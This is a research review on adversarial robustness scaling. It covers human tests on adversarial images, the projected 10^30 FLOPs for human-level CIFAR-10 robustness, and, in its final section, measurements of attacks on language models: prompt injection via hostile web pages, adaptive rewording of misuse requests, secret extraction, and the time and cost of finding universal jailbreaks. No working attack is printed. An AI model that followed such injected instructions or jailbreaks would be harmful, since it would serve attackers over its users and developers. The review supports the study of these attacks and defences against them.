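Earlier studies tested people on adversarial images mostly to learn whether the changes affect human vision at all. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people ImageNet pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered the pictures to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The budget was 32 brightness levels, eight times the usual budget for ImageNet.

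Such large changes might cause errors just by degrading the image, so as a control the researchers also tested the same change flipped upside down. People made more errors when the change was the right way up. In another part of the experiment, the image belonged to neither of the two classes people could choose from (for example, an aeroplane in a test about cats and dogs), and people chose the class the attack targeted more often than expected by chance.

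In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) analyse what appears to be the same group of 38 people and find that the adversarial change increased errors by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. When they removed the time limit from the cat-and-dog test, the error rate was still 13.5% with the adversarial change and 8.9% with the control, although Elsayed and colleagues had believed that people with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that part of the effect may come from changes that hide important details.

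The main experiments used budgets from 2 to 16 brightness levels, with about 390 people in each experiment and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of one picture and chose the copy that looked more like a given class. For example, they might see two copies of an omelette, one altered slightly towards "cat" and the other towards another class, and choose the more cat-like one. Across the experiments, participants agreed with the networks on about 53% to 57% of trials, where chance is 50%. In tests like the omelette example with a budget of 2, people agreed on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the images agreed on 85.3%.

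This shows that people are sensitive to the changes, but it is weak evidence of how accurate they are. When participants had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors even at a budget of 16, twice the CIFAR-10 budget. These pictures were photographs with far more detail than CIFAR-10 images, so the result doesn't contradict the 727 invalid images. But it is a reason not to assume that a similar share of images would be invalid in other datasets.

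Agreement between people and networks also depends on the design of the test. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people can often predict the wrong label a machine will give. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied that much of this agreement comes from educated guesses, which people make using features such as colour and the small number of answer options. When they controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and the attack method, agreement fell to near chance.

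### Larger effects with robust networks

Adversarially trained networks can produce image changes that affect people much more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 online participants each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories. The changes had an ℓ2 norm of up to 30, and random changes of that size barely affect people.

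Changes of length 30, generated with an adversarially trained network, led people to choose a category other than the original in about 90% of answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes generated with an ordinary network of the same design had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. People were still more robust than the networks, and needed changes about twice as large to make errors at the same rate.

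These budgets are much larger than the ones on the leaderboard. The pictures have 150,528 colour values, so a change of length 30 spread evenly over them moves each value by about 20 brightness levels. The standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1. Even with the most effective network, people did not choose the intended category 10% of the time until the change reached a length of 9, so the standard ImageNet attack probably shifts few human answers to the intended category. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 would allow a length of 12 in pictures this size. The comparison is rough because the attacks use different norms and CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, but it is consistent with the finding that some attacked CIFAR-10 images appear to belong to a different class.

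Small changes can also make pictures easier for people to recognise. *L-WISE* (2024) does this by strengthening a picture's true class. In one picture, however, the method added what looks like a second antelope.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports that changes within the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 misled people too. He showed a lecture audience two pictures, one of a house and one of the sea, that an attack had altered to fool a defence he helped design. Choosing from a short list of answers, most of the audience took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. Fort argues that benchmarks should not count such cases as failures. His test is weak evidence of how common these cases are, because it used only two hand-picked pictures and a short answer list, particularly given what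 Dujmović and colleagues found about such lists.

### Consequences for benchmarks

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This would make 100% a more sensible target, but their list of 727 images can't be reused for every network. AutoAttack changes images differently for each network, so an image that becomes unrecognisable when one network is attacked may stay clear when another is. People would have to label the attacked images again for each new record-holding network.

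The procedure also favours the network that supplied the images, because participants saw only the images it got wrong, and removing any of those could only raise its score. If some of the 7,371 images it got right were also invalid, a fair test would exclude them too. The result also depends on the rule for validity. The average person was wrong on about 330 of the 1,902 images counted as valid, so a stricter rule would remove more images and raise the network's score further.

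Researchers can instead use attacks that leave the class recognisable, and check this with people beforehand. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* did so for an attack that covers pictures with geometric masks. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, while the accuracy of most tested models often fell sharply from the easy level on. The human test used only 25 pictures per level and ten classes, and the attack has no ℓ∞ budget, so the method can help check whether an attack is valid, but the result is not a measure of human accuracy on the standard benchmark.

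Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack they use in training. The network is then trained to label as "horse" a picture that a person might reasonably call a dog. They do not measure how often this happens, so its effect on robust accuracy and on the fitted ceiling near 90% is unknown.

"Human-level" accuracy could mean 90.46% on the full test or 96.46% on the valid images, and the WideResNet-94-16 is about 17 points short of either. A network that reached one of these scores could still classify images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.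 Each of the four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time. Their average had to be close to 50%, because every answer matched one network in the pair and contradicted the other, but any single network could have agreed with people much more often.

The more informative test used 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, which had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people on 67.3% of answers, while pairs of people agreed on 81.3%. Networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people significantly more often, which suggests that higher scores on the leaderboard won't by themselves bring networks closer to human judgement. The result does not lower the networks' robust accuracy, because these pictures lie well outside the perturbation budget of any natural photograph.

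## The projected compute for human-level robustness

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that human-level robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs of training compute. The paper gives no worked derivation, but its fitted constants are enough to reconstruct one. According to these constants, 10³⁰ FLOPs would bring a network within two points of the human estimate, and no amount of compute would close the rest of the gap.

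### From the fitted constants to 10³⁰

The three-term formula adds up the loss caused by limited network size N, the loss caused by limited data D, and an irreducible loss E. Training compute C is about 7,822 × N × D, so a larger network leaves compute for fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues find the split with the lowest loss:

$$N^*=G\left(\frac{C}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad D^*=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

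The rest of the derivation is arithmetic with the published constants, which the paper doesn't spell out. G is about 0.48. For 10³⁰ FLOPs, the best network has 2.8 trillion parameters and trains on 45 trillion images. If those images are perfect (an FID of 0), the predicted loss is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\approx 0.007+0.007+0.48=0.494$$

The fitted line from loss to accuracy turns 0.494 into 88.7%. With the best split at every level of compute, the whole calculation reduces to one formula for perfect images:

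$$\text{accuracy (\%)}\approx 89.8-3{,}510\times C^{-0.1174}$$

The second term is the distance to the ceiling. Halving it takes about 370 times the compute (2^(1/0.1174)). The next table gives the results for perfect images and for the best images in the study, which had an FID of 1.65. The table assumes an unlimited supply of both.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Perfect images | Best images in the study |
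|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10²¹, the 2024 record network | 78.2% | 73.7% |
| 10²³ | 82.8% | 77.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 85.7% | 80.2% |
| 10³⁰ | 88.7% | 82.8% |
| Unlimited | 89.8% | 83.7% |

With perfect images, increasing compute 7,000-fold from the 2024 record, to 10²⁵ FLOPs, adds 7.5 points of accuracy, and increasing it another 100,000-fold, to 10³⁰, adds only 3. The 10³⁰ estimate is so large because it falls on a nearly flat part of the curve, where a small change in the target accuracy changes the required compute by orders of magnitude. An accuracy of 88% takes about 10²⁸ FLOPs, 89% takes about 10³¹ and 89.5% takes about 10³⁵, and the curve never reaches 90%.

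The human estimate is 90.46%, slightly above the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues treat the two as matching, which is reasonable given how uncertain both are. But "reaching" human performance then has to mean coming close to it, and they don't define how close. The predictions are also for a PGD attack, while the human estimate comes from AutoAttack images. Subtracting the usual one percentage point for AutoAttack gives a comparable prediction of about 87.7% at 10³⁰ FLOPs, nearly three points below the human estimate.

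### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

The projection depends most on the assumption of perfect images. With the best generator in the study, accuracy levels off at 83.7% however much compute goes into training. Training on perfect images would reach the same accuracy with about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 230 times the compute of the 2024 record. On this fit, improving the generator would therefore raise accuracy more than any increase in scale.

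Such a generator would have to produce 45 trillion different images after learning from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An FID of 0 doesn't guarantee that variety, because FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. A generator that copied the training images would score close to 0 while adding no new data.

The result also depends on the choice of fit, as the calculations below show. The second row includes the runs that the researchers left out of their main fit.

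| Fit | Images | Accuracy at 10³⁰ FLOPs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-term formula | Perfect | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| Three-term formula, all runs included | Perfect | 88.1% | 89.0% |
| Formula with quality limit | Perfect | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Three-term formula | FID 1.65 | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| Formula with quality limit | FID 1.76 | about 79% | about 79% |

These small differences in points correspond to large differences in compute. With all runs included, reaching 88.7% takes about 10³⁴ FLOPs instead of 10³⁰. With the quality limit, reaching 88.7% is impossible. Rounding also affects the compute estimate, because any value of E between 0.475 and 0.485 rounds to the published 0.48. Reaching 89% accuracy takes 5 × 10²⁹ FLOPs at the lower end of that range and 4 × 10³³ at the upper end.

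The envelope method, which has no irreducible loss, gives a much lower estimate. If its predicted loss keeps falling at the same rate beyond 10²⁵ FLOPs, it passes the level corresponding to 90.46% accuracy before 10²⁶ FLOPs, even with existing images. The power law of Debenedetti and colleagues also has no ceiling, but it holds the training recipe fixed and puts 90% accuracy at about 10³⁷ FLOPs. Because its exponent is rounded, the figure could be anywhere from about 10³¹ to 10⁵⁵ FLOPs.

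Fits with an irreducible loss describe the CIFAR-10 runs well, and some limit must exist because attacks make some images unrecognisable. However, the runs provide little evidence of where the limit is. For the largest network trained on 100 million of the best images, the formula attributes 0.56 of a total loss of 0.73 to the irreducible term. That estimate comes only from how the losses flatten over a thousandfold range of compute, and 10³⁰ FLOPs is about four billion times the top of that range.

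Part of the irreducible loss probably comes from the training recipe. The researchers used label smoothing, which trains a network to be about 90% confident in the correct label instead of certain. Such a network has some loss even when all its answers are correct. The loss also combines clean and attacked performance in proportions set by TRADES. A different recipe or architecture could therefore change E and the line relating loss to accuracy, which could raise or lower the 89.8% ceiling.

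The human target is just as uncertain, because nobody labelled the attacked images that the network got right. If people would mislabel 5% of them, human accuracy is 86.8% instead of 90.46%, and the formula for perfect images reaches 86.8% at about 10²⁶ FLOPs. Subtracting a percentage point from the network's score to allow for AutoAttack raises this to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. The assumed 5% error rate therefore lowers the compute estimate by a factor of between 200 and 10,000.

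### 10³⁰ FLOPs beside the largest training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that 10³⁰ FLOPs would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the H100 class, a type of AI chip that was standard for large training runs in 2024. That is 75 million GPU-years, more than any university laboratory could supply. Even the researchers' own study, with 238 training runs at a national laboratory, used only a little over 10²² FLOPs in total.

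Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, lists xAI's language model Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Newer models may have used more. A training run of 10³⁰ FLOPs would take about 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. At the same efficiency, a run 2,000 times as large would take about 56 million H100-years, 620 terawatt-hours and a trillion dollars. The electricity would be about 15% of what the United States generated in 2023. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and would need about 37 years to complete the run. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, would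 need about 15 years.

These times shorten quickly if training compute keeps growing steadily. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The next table starts from Grok 4's release in July 2025 and shows when a single training run would reach 10³⁰ FLOPs under different assumptions.

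| Yearly growth of the largest run | Date of the first 10³⁰ FLOP run |
|---|---|
| 6 times | Late 2029 |
| 5 times | Spring 2030 |
| 4 times | Around the start of 2031 |
| 5 times until the end of 2027, then 2.9 times | Mid-2031 |
| 2.5 times | Late 2033 |

The last two rows reflect reasons to expect slower growth. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer training runs and warns that an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 2.9-fold. Chip supply could also limit growth, since the computing power sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. Leading developers can outpace that by taking a larger share of the total, but only for a time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute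 at the end of 2025, so they still had room to increase their share.

A more direct estimate looks at physical limits. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from 2024, concludes that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs will likely be feasible by 2030, a fifth of what the CIFAR-10 estimate requires. It gives separate ranges for each constraint:

- Electricity for a network of data centres across the United States would allow 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOPs.
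- Chip production would allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOPs.
- The time that signals need to pass through a network, which limits how much training fits into a few months, would allow 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOPs.

The institute also considers the supply of text and other data, but that limit wouldn't apply to generated pictures. A run of 10³⁰ FLOPs by 2030 therefore falls in the upper part of the plausible range for electricity and chips. Money could be the tighter limit. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a national project that spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of the American economy as the Apollo programme at its peak. With the chips of the time, this would pay for a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, an eighth of the compute required. Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* still projects that compute will keep growing until 2030, and lists investor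 sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

These trends describe companies' spending on commercial language models, and nobody has a comparable reason to train on CIFAR-10. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, the 2024 record run would have cost about $1,400. A run a thousand times larger would have cost about $1.4 million, though a small laboratory would probably pay more for the same computation. On the curve, such a run would gain about 5.6 points, even with existing generators. No published network was trained with nearly this much compute, so the supply of compute evidently doesn't limit CIFAR-10 scores. If the compute used in the largest CIFAR-10 run grew fivefold a year from its 2024 level, it would reach 10³⁰ FLOPs around the end of 2036.

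The resulting network would have little practical use. It would need 2.8 trillion parameters to sort tiny images into ten classes, and classifying each one would take about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or one to two seconds on an H100 at the speeds implied above.

### Why the number doesn't transfer to larger tasks

The estimate can't be rescaled for larger images or other kinds of data. A 224×224-pixel photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same WideResNet would need roughly 49 times as much compute per image. The loss constants would change too, and nobody knows by how much, because they depend on the variety of the images, the number of classes and the perturbation budget.

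ImageNet results suggest a different curve. AdvXL used about 12 times the compute of the earlier Swin-L and scored 11.4 points higher under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a gain of only about 2.5 points for 12 times the compute of the 2024 record. Much of AdvXL's advantage came from more than a billion varied web images. CIFAR-10 has no equivalent, and its image generators have to learn from the same small dataset. Robustness may therefore improve much more with scale on benchmarks that have plenty of real data. But harder tasks may also have lower ceilings, which the CIFAR-10 fit can't be used to estimate.

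### Results since April 2024

The new WideResNets in the 2024 paper scored 1.1 to 1.4 points more than the curve predicted. Since then, the only higher CIFAR-10 score that doesn't depend on a weakness in AutoAttack is 74.97%, which Wu and colleagues reported for a vision transformer. Their experiments are a harder test of the formula, because it was fitted only to WideResNets.

The comparison requires an estimate of the transformers' training compute. ViT-B/2 has about 85 million parameters in its standard form, and ViT-L/2 has about 300 million. Both split a CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches and use each parameter once per patch. With the usual ten attack steps, one training image takes about 1.2 trillion FLOPs for ViT-B/2 and 4.4 trillion for ViT-L/2, and each epoch covers 50,000 images. By these estimates, the longest run took about 17 times as much compute as the shortest, which is close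 to the 16-fold difference in reported training times.

The predictions in the next table use only the amount of compute, assume the best split and an FID of 1.65, and subtract a point for AutoAttack.

| Network and training length | Estimated compute (FLOPs) | Predicted | Reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 69.4% | 71.31% | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/2, 6,000 epochs | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 71.0% | 72.52% | 1.5 |
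| ViT-L/2, 2,000 epochs | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 71.2% | 72.17% | 1.0 |
| ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 73.2% | 74.97% | 1.8 |

The transformers beat the predictions by 1.0 to 1.9 points, only slightly more than the WideResNets did. The curve therefore predicts the gain from extra compute fairly well even for a different architecture. The transformer that set the new record scored 1.26 points higher than the 2024 network. It used about 1.6 times as much compute, which should add about 0.5 points according to the curve. The remaining 0.7 or so may come from the architecture, longer training on the same images, or chance, since each score has a standard error of over 0.4 points.

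A WideResNet would need about three times the 2024 record's FLOPs to match the transformer, so the transformer appears to be about twice as efficient. That gain is useful in practice but very small compared with the 700-million-fold increase needed to reach 10³⁰ FLOPs.

No new method since April 2024 has clearly raised CIFAR-10 scores above the scaling curve. MeanSparse appeared to, until a stronger attack removed its gain. But two years is a short time, and fewer people seem to be working on the benchmark. Earlier changes of method produced much larger gains than the curve allows for. In 2019, the TRADES loss raised the score of an unchanged architecture by nine points. Gaining nine points over the 2024 record through scale alone, with existing generators, would take several hundred million times the compute. Another nine-point gain from a new method would make the 10³⁰ estimate obsolete,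 but a gain of that size is harder to achieve at 74% than it was at 44%.

### A theoretical estimate for ImageNet

A separate line of work derives the necessary network size from theory. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study networks that fit their training data closely and still change their outputs smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which certified networks also keep small. For n training examples of d numbers each and a network with p parameters, they prove that

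$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels, and ε (unrelated to the perturbation budget) is how far the training error falls below that noise. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order of √d. To keep it at a fixed level as d grows, a network needs about n × d parameters.

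The proof uses a counting argument. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 at random. On the data the theorem covers, a smooth function stays close to its average almost everywhere, so it has little chance of fitting many random labels. Bubeck and Sellke show that a function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n examples with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family of networks with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the data only if p is at least about nd/L².

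They then apply the rule to a version of ImageNet with 14 million images, each made up of about 200,000 numbers. Multiplying the two gives almost 3 trillion parameters. However, real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than their pixel count suggests, and the researchers guess that this "effective dimension" is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller. They therefore estimate that a good robust ImageNet model would need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ for the robust networks of the time. They call the discussion "highly speculative".

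The number of parameters required depends largely on the guess about dimension. Bubeck and Sellke mention another study that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 600 million parameters. AdvXL already has about a billion. But Bubeck and Sellke doubt that such estimates suit their theorem, because data packed into a small region can behave as though it had more dimensions.

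Their check on MNIST's handwritten digits is somewhat encouraging. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The rule predicts 1 to 10 million parameters for an effective dimension of 15 to 150. This is closer than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which predicts only tens of thousands, but the wide range for the dimension makes the test easy to pass.

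Several other assumptions separate the theorem from benchmark scores:

- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the condition that smooth functions stay close to their average. It holds for Gaussian data and points on a sphere, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels must contain noise, and the network must fit the training data more closely than the noise level. A trainer who stops earlier can avoid the conclusion.
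- The theorem measures smoothness in the ℓ2 norm, whereas the usual ImageNet benchmark uses ℓ∞. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a similar law holds there but do not prove it.
- It concerns the fit to training examples, and benchmarks measure accuracy on new ones.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to data that does not satisfy the first condition, but the gap between training and test images remains. On CIFAR-10, a model can have enough parameters to fit the training images smoothly and still not be robust on new ones. The dataset has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so the rule requires only about 150 million parameters, even without any reduction for effective dimension. The WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million, but it scored only 57.20% under AutoAttack when trained without additional images.

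## Scaling measurements on language models

Studies of language models show that some developers have made their models much harder to attack, which is more encouraging than the CIFAR-10 results. But the studies don't suggest that any model will soon withstand every attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI systems, has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

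Text has no natural counterpart to the perturbation budget. People can reword a sentence in many ways without changing its meaning, while changing one word can reverse that meaning. Researchers therefore usually report how often attacks succeed, or how much compute, time or money an attacker needs.

### Model size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, revised 2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested two families of models. Pythia has ten models of similar design, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, and they tested models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

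Six of the seven tasks had two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The researchers report the attack success rate, which leaves out mistakes made without an attack, unlike robust error. The 2024 record network on CIFAR-10, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, has an attack success rate of 21%.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task about word length, size made no difference. Size had less effect in the Qwen2.5 family, except on the seventh task, refusing harmful requests, where larger models were consistently more robust. Those models had already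 received safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the difference.

More attack compute raised the success rate much more predictably. The researchers describe the relationship with a straight line in log odds:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's compute, and a and b are fitted constants. If a is 1, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a success rate of 1% rises to about 9%, and another tenfold increase in compute raises it to about 50%. Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra compute helped the attacker less, but this pattern did not hold for every task and attack.

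In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model to create 200 new examples, then trained it on a mixture of attacked and clean text. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds lowered it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers.

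This adversarial training also took little compute. Before it, an attack on a spam-detecting Pythia model succeeded half the time using a millionth of the compute spent pretraining the model. After adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, this is about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to attack one email and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for the training.

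Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute, because each round used more. They also stayed more robust when the attack changed a different part of the text than in training. In the setting least like training, no model reliably stayed robust, so the low attack success rates above apply mainly to attacks similar to those used in training.

### Attack compute against defence compute

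Howe and colleagues also calculated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted attack compute against training compute, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that a defender who doubles training compute forces the attacker to double attack compute.

Every slope was below 1, which favours the attacker. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who uses four times the resources only doubles the resources the attacker needs. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

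But larger models were harder to attack, and their curves lay closer to the point where attack and defence take equal compute. The researchers conclude that if this shift continues as models grow, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model could take more compute than defending it. They do not estimate how large the model would have to be. Training the same model more can't produce this reversal while the slope stays below 1, so the projection depends entirely on the trend across model sizes.

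The evidence for that trend is limited. The researchers evaluated each model on 500 examples, so a 2% success rate means about ten successful attacks, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. They gave the smallest models 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only five, to keep total compute similar. As a result, the curves for the largest models, which matter most for the extrapolation, have very few points.

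Equal compute would not make attacker and defender evenly matched either, because the attack figure covers a single input, while adversarial training is done once and protects every later input. The study also leaves out other defences, such as separate models that screen requests and answers. Howe and colleagues suggest that more efficient adversarial training might change the slopes in the defender's favour.

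### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they use more compute when they write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports how this inference-time compute affected the robustness of two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers, who were also at OpenAI, did no adversarial training for these tests.

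Longer reasoning helped most on tasks with a clear correct response. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore text written by the attacker. For any fixed attacker effort, the attacker's success rate approached zero as reasoning compute grew, although in some cases it rose first. When the model had to use a web page containing hostile instructions to answer a question, more reasoning reduced the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings.

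Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a collection of 35 published attacks that used misuse requests, which ask for help with something harmful. But an automated attacker that could adapt its requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's success to ambiguity, because many of the reworded requests had legitimate uses and answering them did not clearly break the model's rules. The invalid images in the CIFAR-10 test pose a similar problem, since an attack can count as a success even when the expected answer is no longer clearly right.

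Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They collected 20 successful attacks at each of five levels of reasoning, then tried each attack at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

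Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. If every attempt is equally likely to succeed, each average has a standard error of roughly 20%, because it is based on 20 successes. The gap between the lowest and highest levels is then about two standard errors, and the three middle levels are indistinguishable.

More reasoning did not help in every case. At all but the lowest level of reasoning effort, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs where the model reasoned longest than on typical inputs. The researchers found that the model sometimes got stuck in unproductive reasoning.

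They also tested a version of o1 on images altered within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and its accuracy rose with more reasoning. But the alterations had been computed to fool a different model, Google's Bard, which makes this a weaker test than AutoAttack. Accuracy on the unaltered images rose too, so part of the gain may reflect better image recognition.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, largely confirmed these results on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). One model, QwQ-32B, resisted about 35% of hostile instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Its resistance to attempts to extract a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. The researchers think more reasoning helped mainly because the prompts told the models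 to ignore other instructions. Robustness to harmful requests hardly changed, as in OpenAI's adaptive tests.

These gains apply only when the attacker can't see the reasoning. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for unsafe content, longer reasoning made the results worse. On hostile instructions, one model's score fell from about 90% to below 20%. If each token has a small probability p of revealing something harmful, the probability that at least one of L tokens does so is

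$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If p is one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. But unsafe content in the reasoning does not always cause harm. A model may reason about a hostile instruction without following it, and an attacker who wanted to change the final answer then gains nothing.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, compares types of request. The Decoder reports a 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

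| System | Type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in the AISI comparison | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Comparison by request type, 2025 | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Comparison by request type, 2025 | Other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The roughly fortyfold increase between the first two rows comes from only two systems. AISI has studied more than 30 systems since 2023, though not all for their safeguards. It found that some recent systems still failed against basic, widely known jailbreaks. According to Davies, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

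These figures are not enough to estimate a rate of progress. A fortyfold increase in six months implies a doubling about every five weeks. At that rate, seven hours would have grown to about 280 after another six months, but the figure for GPT-5.5 was six hours. The GPT-5.5 test covered cyberattacks, while the earlier figures were for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so the lower figure doesn't show that safeguards got worse. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the test, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

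The UK AI Security Institute also found little connection between a model's general ability and its robustness. Scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success between models (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards. Howe and colleagues similarly found that size alone does not reliably make a model robust.

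In its July 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At the chip's peak speed, that is about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs, over 500 times the compute used to train the 2024 CIFAR-10 record network. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of pre-release testing, according to a summary of the same document by the security vendor Penligent. Some took only hours to find, although the testers had more access than ordinary users.

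FAR.AI, the research nonprofit where most of Howe's team worked, measures cost in dollars instead. For *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models with 1,500 automated attacks each, based on publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200.

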